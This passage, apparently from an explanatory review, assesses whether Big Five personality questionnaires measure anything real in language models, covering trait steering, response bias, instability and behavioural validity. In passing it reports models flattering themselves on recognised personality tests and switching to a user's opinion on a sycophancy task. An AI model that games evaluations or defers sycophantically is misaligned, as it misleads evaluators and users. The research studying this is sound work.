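The paper's explanation is that the prompts contained no examples of a completed questionnaire, so a model had to infer from the instructions alone that it should take on a character, read a statement and choose a rating. Instruction tuning trains models to follow such instructions. A base model may give some items the same extreme rating whatever character it is assigned, or it may associate an item's phrasing with unrelated text from its training and miss the meaning.

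Among instruction-tuned models, larger ones usually did better. The correlation between matching scales rose from 0.69 to 0.87 to 0.90 as Flan-PaLM went from 8 to 62 to 540 billion parameters. The last step made the model almost nine times larger but raised the correlation by only 0.03, and Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the benefit may level off. They note that the same models also improve with size at reading comprehension and reasoning, and hypothesise that the same mechanisms explain both trends.

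This is plausible, although the study did not test it directly. If models pass the personality tests because they are good at understanding instructions and keeping track of a character, then passing is evidence of a skill rather than a disposition.

### Turning a trait up or down

The second half of the study was about changing the scores. Serapio-García and colleagues adapted a list of 70 adjectives that Lewis Goldberg had used to mark the Big Five, and a trained psychometrician filled gaps in the list, bringing it to 104 adjectives in opposing pairs such as "silent" and "talkative". Qualifiers like "a bit", "very" and "extremely" gave nine levels for each trait, from "extremely silent" through "neither silent nor talkative" to "extremely talkative".

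To make the vegan who loves country music slightly less extraverted than average, at level 4 of 9, the researchers would add to the biography that the character is "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent", and also a bit timid, inactive, unassertive and unadventurous. At level 7, they would instead add "I'm extraverted, energetic, talkative, bold, active, assertive, and adventurous." At level 9, they would put "extremely" before each of those adjectives. The model then answers the 300 items as that character.

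In the first experiment, the researchers changed one trait at a time. They combined five traits, each at nine levels, with the 50 biographies to make 2,250 prompts. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models and calculated a rank correlation, which shows how consistently the scores rise as the requested level rises. The correlation averaged at least 0.80 for 11 of the 12 models. Traits that the prompt did not mention stayed fairly steady, though conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted more than the rest.

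A rank correlation can be high even when the effect is small. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores mostly followed the order of the levels, but they moved by only 0.78 points on average between the lowest level and the highest, out of a possible 4. Flan-PaLM 540B's scores moved by 3.67 points.

The second experiment set all five traits at once, each to "extremely low" or "extremely high". Pairing each of the 32 possible combinations with each of the 50 biographies gave 1,600 prompts. This was harder for all the models. The table shows GPT-4o's median scores on the 1–5 scale.

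| Trait | Changed alone: lowest and highest level | Changed with the other four: lowest and highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.02 and 4.90 | 1.23 and 4.57 |
| Agreeableness | 1.07 and 4.66 | 1.88 and 4.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.23 and 4.85 | 1.75 and 3.95 |
| Neuroticism | 1.27 and 4.60 | 2.08 and 4.32 |
| Openness | 1.12 and 4.42 | 1.80 and 4.17 |

GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B still shifted each trait by about 2.5 points on average, and GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 1. Extraversion was the easiest trait to control, perhaps because people write about it so much. The second experiment is more realistic for a developer, since a useful assistant needs a combination of traits. A tutor, for example, should be both patient and organised, and a prompt that makes it more patient may also make it less organised.

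These results show that the models understood the adjectives, but not whether their behavior also changed outside the questionnaire. A capable model that has just read that it is "extremely talkative" should agree that it talks a lot.

### From the questionnaire to social media posts

Serapio-García and colleagues had so far checked questionnaires only against other questionnaires, so they added a writing task. They gave the 2,250 descriptions from the single-trait experiment to Flan-PaLM 540B, Llama 2-Chat 70B, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and GPT-4o, and asked the models to write Facebook status updates as each character, on topics such as work, family and romance. They aimed for 225,000 updates from Flan-PaLM and 1.125 million from each of the others. Apply Magic Sauce, a program trained on real people's status updates, then estimated the writer's Big Five traits from the text.

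The questionnaire scores and the program's estimates correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The posts also clearly reflected the level requested in the prompt, with average rank correlations ranging from 0.68 for Flan-PaLM to 0.82 for GPT-4o. The highest single correlation was 0.89, for GPT-4o's agreeableness, and the lowest was 0.47, for Flan-PaLM's openness.

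When Flan-PaLM played characters with extremely low neuroticism, its most frequent words included "happy", "relaxing" and "wonderful", while for characters with extremely high neuroticism they included "hate", "depressed" and "stressed".

This is the best evidence in the study, because the models wrote open-ended text of a kind that people read. It supports the claim that a short prompt can predictably change how a model writes. The comparison with people is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the prompts pushed many scores to extremes that few people reach, and a wider spread of scores tends to raise a correlation. Second, the same adjectives appeared in the prompts for both the questionnaire and the posts, so the two results had a common cause, whereas studies of people don't write the trait into both tasks beforehand. PsychoBench's test with heroes and psychopaths had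 the same weakness.

The researchers hoped the task would discourage models from copying the adjectives into their posts, but it did not always do so. In one published example of high openness, the character calls itself "pretty adventurous and spontaneous", and "spontaneous" is one of the adjectives for openness.

Another example shows that adjusting a trait can have unwanted side effects. A character with extremely low openness wrote angry posts about liberals, welfare and guns. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that examples like this may reflect biases in the training data. But their prompt for low openness described the character as "extremely socially conservative" and "extremely unintelligent", because the adjective list includes politics and intellect under openness. A company that used this list to make its assistant less whimsical could also change the assistant's politics.

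Writing posts as a fictional person also differs from helping a user. The model wrote each post in response to a single request, and no one replied. The authors acknowledge that this gives only a partial picture and want later studies to use multi-turn conversations.

### The authors' warnings

Developers who can adjust a chatbot's personality this easily can also misuse that ability. Serapio-García and colleagues are most concerned about persuasion. They cite research in which agents were better at encouraging and supporting particular behaviours when their personality matched the user's, and other research in which personality matching made real persuasive messages more effective. A health service could use this to help someone stop smoking, but a scammer or a political campaign could also use it on people who would notice only that the chatbot was easy to talk to.

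They are also concerned that a more human-seeming chatbot may harm users' well-being and privacy, and that prompts that add emotion could help machine-written misinformation evade detection. Some detection methods look for the flat emotional tone typical of factual text from language models.

The researchers also see benefits. Developers could use the tests to check a model before release, and could steer it away from the very low agreeableness and high neuroticism that tend to come with toxic language. Users might enjoy an assistant whose manner suits them. St John's College, Cambridge reports that the researchers want urgent regulation to keep AI systems transparent and prevent misuse, and have published their data and code so that others can audit models. The college also says they are concerned about "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that seem to develop or worsen during long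 conversations with a chatbot.

### Whose personality did the tests measure?

If a good novelist filled in both personality tests on behalf of 50 characters, the shy characters would score low on extraversion on both tests and the party-goers would score high. The two sets of scores would therefore correlate strongly. This correlation would show that the novelist understands people and can keep a character consistent, but not whether the novelist is shy.

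The 1,250 profiles have the same limitation. They differed only because of their prompts, mainly the biographies the model was told to adopt. Some of these biographies come close to stating the answers to the questionnaire. One character is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family, another is known for being organised, and a third has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out. The high correlations may therefore validate the model's portrayal of characters, but they don't show whether it has a personality of its own.

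Suppose two models play the same 50 characters in the same way, except that the second adds half a point to every character's agreeableness. The second model has a kinder tendency of its own, which a developer would want to detect. But as long as no rating hits the top of the scale, the two models would have identical correlations and the same Cronbach's alpha, because adding the same amount to every score does not change how the scores vary together. The statistics that Serapio-García and colleagues use to establish reliability and validity therefore cannot detect a tendency that a model brings to every character alike.

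Such a tendency would show up in the average scores, where the two tests matched less closely. As Flan-PaLM grew from 8 to 540 billion parameters, its median agreeableness rose from 3.33 to 3.89 on the BFI but showed no noticeable rise on the IPIP-NEO. Whether the larger model appeared more agreeable therefore depended on the test, even though the two tests correlated at 0.90 in that model.

There were also fewer independent characters than 1,250 suggests. Each biography appeared 25 times with small changes to the surrounding text, and two pairs of biographies were nearly identical. The researchers accept part of this point, and say they decided against a conventional factor analysis partly because the repeated biographies did not supply enough random variation between individuals. When they ran one as an exploration, more than 72% of the items grouped under the expected trait for Flan-PaLM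 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

Other research supports reading the results as skill at portrayal. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, used the same biographies and gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the BFI-2. Without the biographies, the models gave the same answer to most items every time, even with more randomness in the output, which left almost no variation to analyse. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, gave models the Big Five answers of 816 real people and asked them to fill in nine other questionnaires as those people. The models reproduced the relationships between the questionnaires very accurately. Because the models were answering as real people, their answers shouldn't be taken as evidence about their own character.

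Serapio-García and colleagues have a reasonable reply. Without biographies, each model would have been a single respondent, so they needed some source of variation. They also call the personality "synthetic" throughout, and claim only that measurements "in the outputs of some LLMs under specific prompting configurations" are reliable and valid. In the published abstract, they write that a model's style can "mimic" human traits. On this reading, the tests measure patterns that people may perceive in the text, regardless of whether anything lies behind them.

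The helpful assistant that users meet is also a character, created partly by training and partly by a prompt that the company writes. A developer who wants to change it needs a model that can play a character consistently and follow instructions about it. The study shows that large instruction-tuned models can do both, at least in questionnaires and posts. For this purpose, a model's skill at playing characters is more useful than a temperament of its own.

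The paper's design can show only that when a prompt describes a character, the questionnaire answers and the posts both reflect that description. It doesn't show how agreeable the ordinary assistant is, or whether its score would predict how it treats a user. The paper sometimes claims more, saying that the test scores capture "latent" personality levels in the models and accurately predict behaviour.

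Tests of models without assigned biographies have given mixed results so far. The profiles in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* stayed consistent over repeated runs, but it was harder to recognise a model from its profile when the language changed. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also reports fairly stable profiles, with personality traits steadier than symptoms of mental illness, but it did not compare them with the models' behaviour outside the tests. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave the IPIP-NEO personality questionnaire to 56 models in their default state, which they consider the most relevant to how people use the models. They concluded that most of the differences between the models came from a tendency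 to favour one end of the rating scale, whatever the item was about.

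## The case that questionnaire answers are not personality

A tendency to favour one end of the scale is only one reason to doubt that a model's questionnaire answers reveal a personality. Some critics argue that language models do not have traits in the psychological sense. Others argue that these tests would miss a model's traits even if it had some. The second objection has better evidence, but the first helps explain why the tests go wrong.

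### Six marks of a trait

*LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists six characteristics that many psychological theories expect of a personality trait. It reviews published studies to see whether models' answers to Big Five tests have these characteristics, and concludes that models fully meet none of them.

| Mark | What it means in a person | What the review found in models |
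|---|---|---|
| Internal cause | Something lasting inside the person produces the behaviour | Answers often hang together, but shift with the format of the test |
| Stability over time | The trait changes slowly | Few studies, with conflicting results |
| Consistency across situations | The trait shows in many settings | Scores change with wording, assigned role and conversation partner |
| Differences between individuals | People differ from one another | Most models give a similar, flattering profile |
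| Relevance to behaviour | The trait influences what the person does | Mixed results |
| Apt description | Trait words sum the person up well | Many items make no sense for a model |

A questionnaire score with no lasting cause inside the model can't predict what the model will do under the next prompt, so it is fair to ask for such a cause, though it need not be a feeling. Something in the network produces the answers, and the dispute is over whether it works like a trait or only reflects learned associations between trait words. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen gave 14 models 272 people's answers to one questionnaire and had the models predict the same people's answers to six others. The models reproduced the human correlations between questionnaires but exaggerated them, which shows only that they have learned how traits go together in people.

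Stability over time means something different for a model. A person's traits persist while the person ages and changes jobs, but a released model's parameters stay fixed until the company updates it. If researchers always took the model's most probable answer to the same prompt, it would pass a retest automatically. A fair test of stability would look for changes that users would notice, such as random variation between conversations or a different manner after an update.

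Zierahn and colleagues' evidence that models are inconsistent across situations includes studies in which researchers told a model to adopt a personality and it did. Those studies shouldn't count, because an actor can play a villain without being an inconsistent person. Changes in score after a trivial rewording are much stronger evidence, since nobody asked the model to change.

The demand for differences between individuals is only partly fair. If every assistant on the market is polite, "polite" still describes each of them. But psychologists built the Big Five to tell people apart, and a test on which all models score alike cannot help a developer choose between them. Developers care most about whether questionnaire answers are relevant to behaviour, and the review found studies on both sides of that question.

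The sceptics set too strict a standard for when a trait word describes a model. Zierahn and colleagues are right that "I leave my belongings around" cannot describe a chatbot. They also call it highly implausible that traits created for people could describe models in a similarly meaningful way. Yet a user who calls a reply curt or warm has described it well enough for a developer to act on, without supposing that the model has a human trait. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues' *Position* (2025) compares giving models these questionnaires to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where it may show a number although the robot has no pulse. That is a good reason not to call the number a pulse, but the number might still be worth recording if it rose whenever the motor was about to fail.

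"Not fully met" also covers very different results. Zierahn and colleagues say the evidence on stability over time is too thin to decide, which differs from finding that models are unstable. People do not fully meet every criterion either, since their behaviour varies with the situation and their ratings of themselves only partly match their friends' ratings of them. The review supports its narrower conclusion that the tests do not measure an equivalent of human personality, but it leaves open whether they measure something else useful.

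### Answers from a character

In 2023, Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds raised a different conceptual objection by describing a chatbot's conversation as role play. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) draws on their account to separate the model from the character it enacts. The same network can serve many conversations at once, even though the "I" in a chatbot's reply seems to refer to one continuous speaker. The chatbot's apparent memories may come from stored logs, a user profile and the company's instructions, which other software reassembles for each reply.

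On the role-play account, when a model rates "worries a lot" as 1, it is giving the answer its current character would give. The same network may play a cheerful tutor for one user and a nervous detective for another, and neither character's answers describe the network itself. Role play also explains why a new instruction can transform a personality profile, and why a character called "helpful assistant" describes itself as kind and calm.

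The idea that the model is playing a character is weak as an explanation because it fits almost any result, since both steady and erratic scores can be put down to the character being played. It is more useful as a warning about self-description. A novelist can write a man who calls himself relaxed but frets throughout the book. Likewise, a character's description of itself is part of the model's performance and may be wrong about the rest of it.

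*A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (2025) proposes that models do have traits, but that these are "distributed" and depend on the input, whereas a person's traits are relatively fixed. If so, a single score means little without the prompt that produced it.

### Asking the same thing again

*Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) tested this dependence on the prompt, using prompts from three earlier research teams' personality tests. One prompt listed the answer options as letters, another listed them as numbers, and the third asked only for a score from 1 to 5. ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models answered the 300 IPIP items with each prompt, then again with the order of the options or the direction of the scale reversed.

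ChatGPT's extraversion score was 4.57 with lettered options, 3.22 with numbered ones and 2.47 with the plain scale. Reversing the plain scale raised the last score to 3.60. For ChatGPT, 29 of 30 comparisons between prompts showed a statistically significant difference, as did between 19 and 26 for the Llama 2 models. In studies of people, the order of the options did not affect personality scores. Gupta and colleagues add that a self-assessment question has no correct answer, so researchers cannot determine which prompt gives the true score.

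The size of these shifts is uncertain because the scores look odd. In one condition, ChatGPT scored about 4 on all five traits, including neuroticism, with hardly any variation among the 60 items for each. It seems more likely that ChatGPT chose nearly the same option every time, and that the scoring did not correct for reversed items, than that it described itself as both very anxious and very well adjusted. Its answers still depended on the prompt, but the shifts might have been smaller with proper scoring.

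*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), by the group behind PsychoBench, reached a more favourable conclusion. The group varied the instructions, wording, language and order of the Big Five Inventory for GPT-3.5 and compared the average scores. Only 7 of 135 comparisons showed a difference above 0.15 points. The two results are compatible because an average over many prompts can be steady even when scores from individual prompts vary, so it is never safe to rely on one prompt.

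Tosato, Helbling and colleagues examined this on a much larger scale in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (AAAI 2026). They collected over two million answers, mostly from open models with between 1 billion and 671 billion parameters, using 250 random question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question. Larger models gave steadier answers, which supports the common reply that instability is a fault of weak models. But even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

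That figure represents fairly modest variation. A model that answered 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other would have a standard deviation of 0.3 for that question, and averaging eight or ten questions into a trait score would cancel out some of this variation. Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour, which is a lot to infer from questionnaires.

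More surprisingly, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering, including versions of Claude and DeepSeek, varied more between runs than models that answered directly. In most families, the reasoning models were also more certain of each answer. Apparently their reasoning led them to a confident 4 in one run and a confident 3 in another. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable model, or one given more time to reason, will describe itself more consistently.

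### Testing again after five days

In *Personality testing of large language models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) gave seven models the same questionnaires twice, five days apart, to see whether their answers stayed the same. They measured agreement between the two sets of answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table shows five of the models on the BFI-2.

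| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.79 | −0.20 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Neuroticism | 0.85 | −0.23 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Openness | 0.91 | −0.17 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o and Llama 3 did well, but GPT-4 did far worse than the older GPT-3.5. No company updated its model between the two tests, so GPT-4 itself had probably not changed. Random sampling of words is a more likely explanation for its result.

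GPT-4's average score for conscientiousness was 3.67 on both occasions, although its answers to the individual items agreed less between occasions than chance would predict. The trait score alone would have made the model look perfectly stable. Other studies that report small variation in trait scores as evidence of a stable profile may have missed similar inconsistency in the individual answers.

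Each of these figures is imprecise because there were only twelve items per trait. Bodroža and colleagues also began with an instruction such as "Pretend you are a human", so they tested how steadily each model played an unspecified person. A defender of the questionnaires could reasonably say that the assistant character might be steadier because training has reinforced it. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives some support for this. Over 20 repetitions of the Big Five Inventory, the trait scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.39, although trait scores could again hide changes in the answers to individual items.

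### Agreeing with opposites

A model's answers can be stable and still be meaningless. Sühr and colleagues gave three models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and compared them with about a million people who had taken it online. They calculated each respondent's "agree bias" by flipping the scores on the reversed items, then subtracting the average for those items from the average for the regular ones. A consistent extravert agrees with "I am extraverted" and disagrees with "I am introverted", so the bias is near zero. Someone who answers 4 to everything averages 4 on the regular items and 2 on the reversed ones, a bias of 2.

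The human average was close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5, three-quarters of what a respondent who always answers 4 would score. GPT-4 scored 0.6. About 11% of people had this habit more strongly than GPT-4, so its score could have come from an ordinary human respondent. This was very unlikely for the other two models.

Sühr and colleagues suggest that models' tendency to agree with questionnaire items may come from training on people's judgements, because people may prefer a model that agrees with them. Whatever its cause, this tendency can create the appearance of a personality. If a model answers 4 to every item, its score on a scale depends only on how many items are scored normally and how many are scored in reverse.

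| Scale | Regular items | Reversed items | Score of a model that always answers 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, Big Five Inventory | 8 | 2 | 3.60 |
| Extraversion, Big Five Inventory | 5 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Neuroticism, IPIP-NEO | 33 | 27 | 3.10 |
| Neuroticism, IPIP-NEO, regular items only | 33 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Neuroticism, IPIP-NEO, reversed items only | 0 | 27 | 2.00 |

For the full neuroticism scale, the score is (33 × 4 + 27 × 2)/60 = 3.1. A researcher who gave this model the Big Five Inventory might report that it is rather open-minded and slightly extraverted. The researcher could also make it look anxious or calm by choosing which items to use.

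Balanced scales remove the false trait, but a model that ignores the questions then scores exactly 3.0 on everything and can be mistaken for an average person. Sühr and colleagues observe in their position paper that people's averages on the five traits are also close to the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample.

### Bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues used the same logic to separate a respondent's trait from its bias. Let F be the average answer to the regular items and R the average answer to the reversed items, before any reversing. On a scale from 1 to 5:

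trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A model that always answers 4 has an F and R of 4, so its trait score is 3 (neutral) and its bias is +1. An anxious person who averages 4 on items like "I worry about things" (F) and 2 on items like "I keep my cool" (R) has a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0.

By the same reasoning, F and R will correlate negatively across a group if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the 56 models. The share of the systematic variation that comes from bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which is 9% for the people and 84% for the models. Across all five traits, this share ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them did not change the pattern.

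Bias also explains many of the high reliability figures in the field. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, including measures of willingness to take risks as well as the five personality scales. When nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, the models' Cronbach's alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96. When half of them were reversed, consistency between items fell almost to zero, and alpha could be negative. The correlation between the proportion of reversed items and consistency was −0.95 in the models and −0.41 in people.

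Response biases also affected behavioural tasks. For example, a model that tends to choose the label "B" looks adventurous in a choice between two lotteries whenever B is the riskier option. Some models leaned toward the high end of a scale and others toward the low end, so Meyer and colleagues doubt that the cause is simply a habit of agreeing with users.

This is the strongest evidence for the sceptics, but it has limits. It concerns differences between models. If training had made every model equally agreeable, bias would account for most of the remaining differences, even though the agreeableness was real. Most of the models were also small. Half of the 46 open ones had about 7.5 billion parameters or fewer, and only ten models were commercial products. The commercial models had about half as much bias as the open ones, averaged over personality and risk, and their bias on agreeableness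 and conscientiousness was no larger than a typical person's. Meyer and colleagues still found substantial instability in Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, so the problem is smaller in better models but still present.

A bias toward agreeing also doesn't explain the high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues reported. The IPIP-NEO has nearly equal numbers of regular and reversed items, so a model that agreed with everything would have had low alphas. Their simulated characters did differ in their answers.

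### Whether the test measures the same thing

To make measurement invariance precise, Sühr and colleagues write the relation between an item and a trait in their position paper as:

answer = α + λ × trait + ε

Here α is the item's starting level, λ (the loading) is how strongly the answer follows the trait, and ε covers everything else. Measurement invariance requires that respondents with the same trait level have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Suppose λ for "worries a lot" is 0.8 in people but 0.1 in models, because training has taught models to deny worrying. A one-point rise in the trait would then raise a person's answer by 0.8 and a model's by only 0.1.

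In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2 personality questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using 100 personas as respondents. In human data, the items form five clear groups, one for each trait, and reversed items point the opposite way from regular ones. None of the models produced the five groups, and only GPT-4 showed even limited separation between regular and reversed items.

They then measured how well the five-trait theory fitted the answers, using an index on which 0.95 or more is acceptable. GPT-4 reached 0.58 at best, GPT-3.5 0.36 and Llama 2 0.32. The simple theory does not fit people well either, as the human figure was only 0.71, although it came from a different questionnaire. For people, though, dividing each trait into three narrower ones raised the average fit to 0.90, and allowing for a general tendency to agree brought it to an acceptable level or close to it.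 The software could not find a solution for the refined theory with the models' answers.

This is not a full test of invariance, because researchers can only compare loadings between groups if the theory fits each group reasonably well, and it did not fit the language models' answers. But the failure shows how misleading alpha can be. Llama 2 had an average alpha of 0.94 and GPT-4 0.92, both higher than the 0.87 for humans, although neither model's answers had the structure that would make those figures meaningful.

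The personas may partly explain the result, since a line such as "I love to hike" reveals little about most traits. But *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) also failed to recover the Big Five from OpenAI models, using two styles of persona prompt. This is notable because Serapio-García led the most favourable study of such tests. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025) found a similar mismatch with a questionnaire about humour. Larger models may do better, since most items grouped under the expected traits for the two strongest models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested.

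### The pull of the flattering answer

PsychoBench's Lying scores suggested that models describe themselves too favourably. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found a way to watch it happen. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a fresh conversation for each batch, and varied how many questions the model saw at once. These are GPT-4's scores:

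| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Scores on every trait moved in the direction that people admire. Salecha and colleagues think the models infer from the questions that someone is assessing their personality. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five random items more than 90% of the time. A model may instead be trying to stay consistent with its earlier flattering answers. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test shifted its scores even when it saw only one question, and so had no earlier answers to match, which favours the researchers' explanation.

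A habit of agreeing cannot explain all of this shift. Reversing the wording of every item reduced it from about 1.2 human standard deviations to 0.54. Newer models were also more biased than older ones. Going from one question to ten moved Llama 2's answers by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. This qualifies the reply that better models are steadier, since they may be steadier within one format and still shift more between formats.

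Models may also recognise the tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and found that many had memorised well-known questionnaires and how to score them. This may make models hard to assess with well-known tests, as it would a job applicant who had read the scoring key.

In a person, social desirability bias is a gap between what someone says and what they are like. That gap is harder to define for a model. Its developers trained it to be agreeable, so a high agreeableness score may be both flattering and accurate. A more serious problem is that GPT-4 scored close to the human average for neuroticism in one format and well below it in another, and the test does not show which score describes the assistant people use.

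### Do models differ from one another?

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) followed their conceptual criticism with the largest test so far. They first assessed whether the items in five Big Five questionnaires made sense for language models. The original items did not meet their standard, but items adapted for models could. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

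Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at 0.92 or higher, so a model's score on one of them nearly determined its scores on the other three. Comparisons between base and instruction-tuned versions suggested that instruction tuning pushes scores toward what people find desirable. This fits with Salecha and colleagues' results and suggests that the tests mostly measure how far a model has learned to present itself well.

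Several studies contradict this view. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* reports that which model is tested explains a substantial part of the variation in scores, and concludes that profiles depend partly on the prompt but are not arbitrary products of it. The review *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* calls reproducible, model-specific answers the most robust finding in its field. In one study it describes, ChatGPT, Claude 3 and Gemini consistently tested as different personality types.

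Both sides may be right, because a difference can be reproducible and still be small. If a model gives nearly the same answers every time, a gap of a tenth of a point between two models will be statistically significant. Type labels exaggerate such gaps, since a model just above the midpoint gets a different letter from one just below it. In the 20 repetitions of the Big Five Inventory, GPT-4o and GPT-5 both scored 4.27 for agreeableness. They scored 3.15 and 3.10 respectively for extraversion, and 4.68 and 4.69 for openness. Only conscientiousness differed much, at 4.12 and 4.69. A developer may therefore be able to identify a model from its questionnaire answers without learning anything important about its manner.

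### What the sceptics would measure instead

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn and colleagues propose that researchers keep studying how models behave, but test how different styles of reply affect the people who work with a model instead of asking whether the model is agreeable. They accept that personality tests might still provide a shared vocabulary for the changeable manner that users notice, if researchers show that the tests capture it. They also want researchers to look separately for characteristics that stay the same in a given model, such as how strictly it follows instructions, how it writes and how readily it adapts. Tests for these would have to pass the checks that the Big Five questionnaires failed. They ask whose idea of a desirable personality the models have learned, and how it affects vulnerable users.

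Sühr and colleagues describe the problems researchers would first have to solve for such tests to work. Researchers have not agreed whether a model counts as one individual or as a population of possible characters. It is also unclear what a representative sample of models would be. One public ranking lists about 4,500 models, but many derive from the same few originals, and new models keep replacing old ones. Researchers do have one advantage over psychologists, because they can ask the same model the same question with a single detail changed, whereas a person would remember the first attempt.

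As an easy improvement to existing questionnaires, Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the direction of the answer scale for half of the items. Nobody has yet tested whether this would separate trait from bias. Meyer and colleagues see more promise in methods that infer a model's tendencies from a very large number of varied judgements and estimate the effects of format instead of assuming there are none.

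Rewriting the questions for models does not seem to be enough. Tosato and colleagues replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects" and made similar changes throughout two questionnaires, but the answers remained just as unstable. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, built a new 300-item questionnaire around what models actually do. The answers of 25 models formed five factors of their own, but those factors did not predict how the models behaved.

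That result counts against part of the sceptics' programme. If the only problem were the use of human traits, a questionnaire made for models should have worked better. The problem may instead be asking a model to describe itself. If so, the most promising of these proposals is the one that ignores a model's self-descriptions and examines its replies.

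## Whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour

Broad traits only loosely predict what a person does in a particular situation, so the standard for a model's personality score should not be too high. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the correlation in people rarely exceeds 0.20. A correlation that weak is hard to detect in any one task, so researchers have compared models' self-descriptions with many kinds of behaviour, from card games to everyday advice.

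### Steadier answers, unrelated behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) first tested how instruction tuning changes a model's answers about itself. They gave the Big Five Inventory and a self-control questionnaire to six base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered every item 27 times, under three sets of standing instructions and three levels of randomness. The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did. Their answers also varied 40% less on the Big Five and 45% less on self-control. Models that reported more self-control tended to report more conscientiousness and less neuroticism, as people do.

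The researchers then gave four tasks to 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from one with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Task | What the model did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would cost it points | The number of cards |
| Social bias | Matched words for two social groups with good or bad attributes | How one-sided the matches were |
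| Honesty | Answered factual questions and stated its confidence, then reviewed the answer and stated it again | The gap between confidence and accuracy, and between the two statements |
| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion | Whether it switched to the user's side |

Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction psychologists have found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

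Qwen3-235B did much better, with 82% of the links running in the human direction, compared with 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Qwen's figure was clearly above chance, but with 12 models in the study, luck alone would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time.

These figures, including the null results, have a weakness. Han and colleagues calculated the links separately for each model, using the differences between its own runs. They tested whether a model that called itself slightly more agreeable under one set of instructions also gave in to users more often under those instructions. If a model's manner hardly changes between runs, this method has little to detect, and even an accurate self-description could show no link.

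Their persona experiment avoids the problem because it greatly changed the self-descriptions. The researchers told the models to be agreeable, then tested whether questionnaire answers or behaviour on the sycophancy task predicted that the persona was in use. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it was in use by about 50 (coefficient 3.95), while the same rise in sycophancy left the odds almost unchanged (coefficient 0.03). A persona with strong self-control likewise raised self-reported self-control but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

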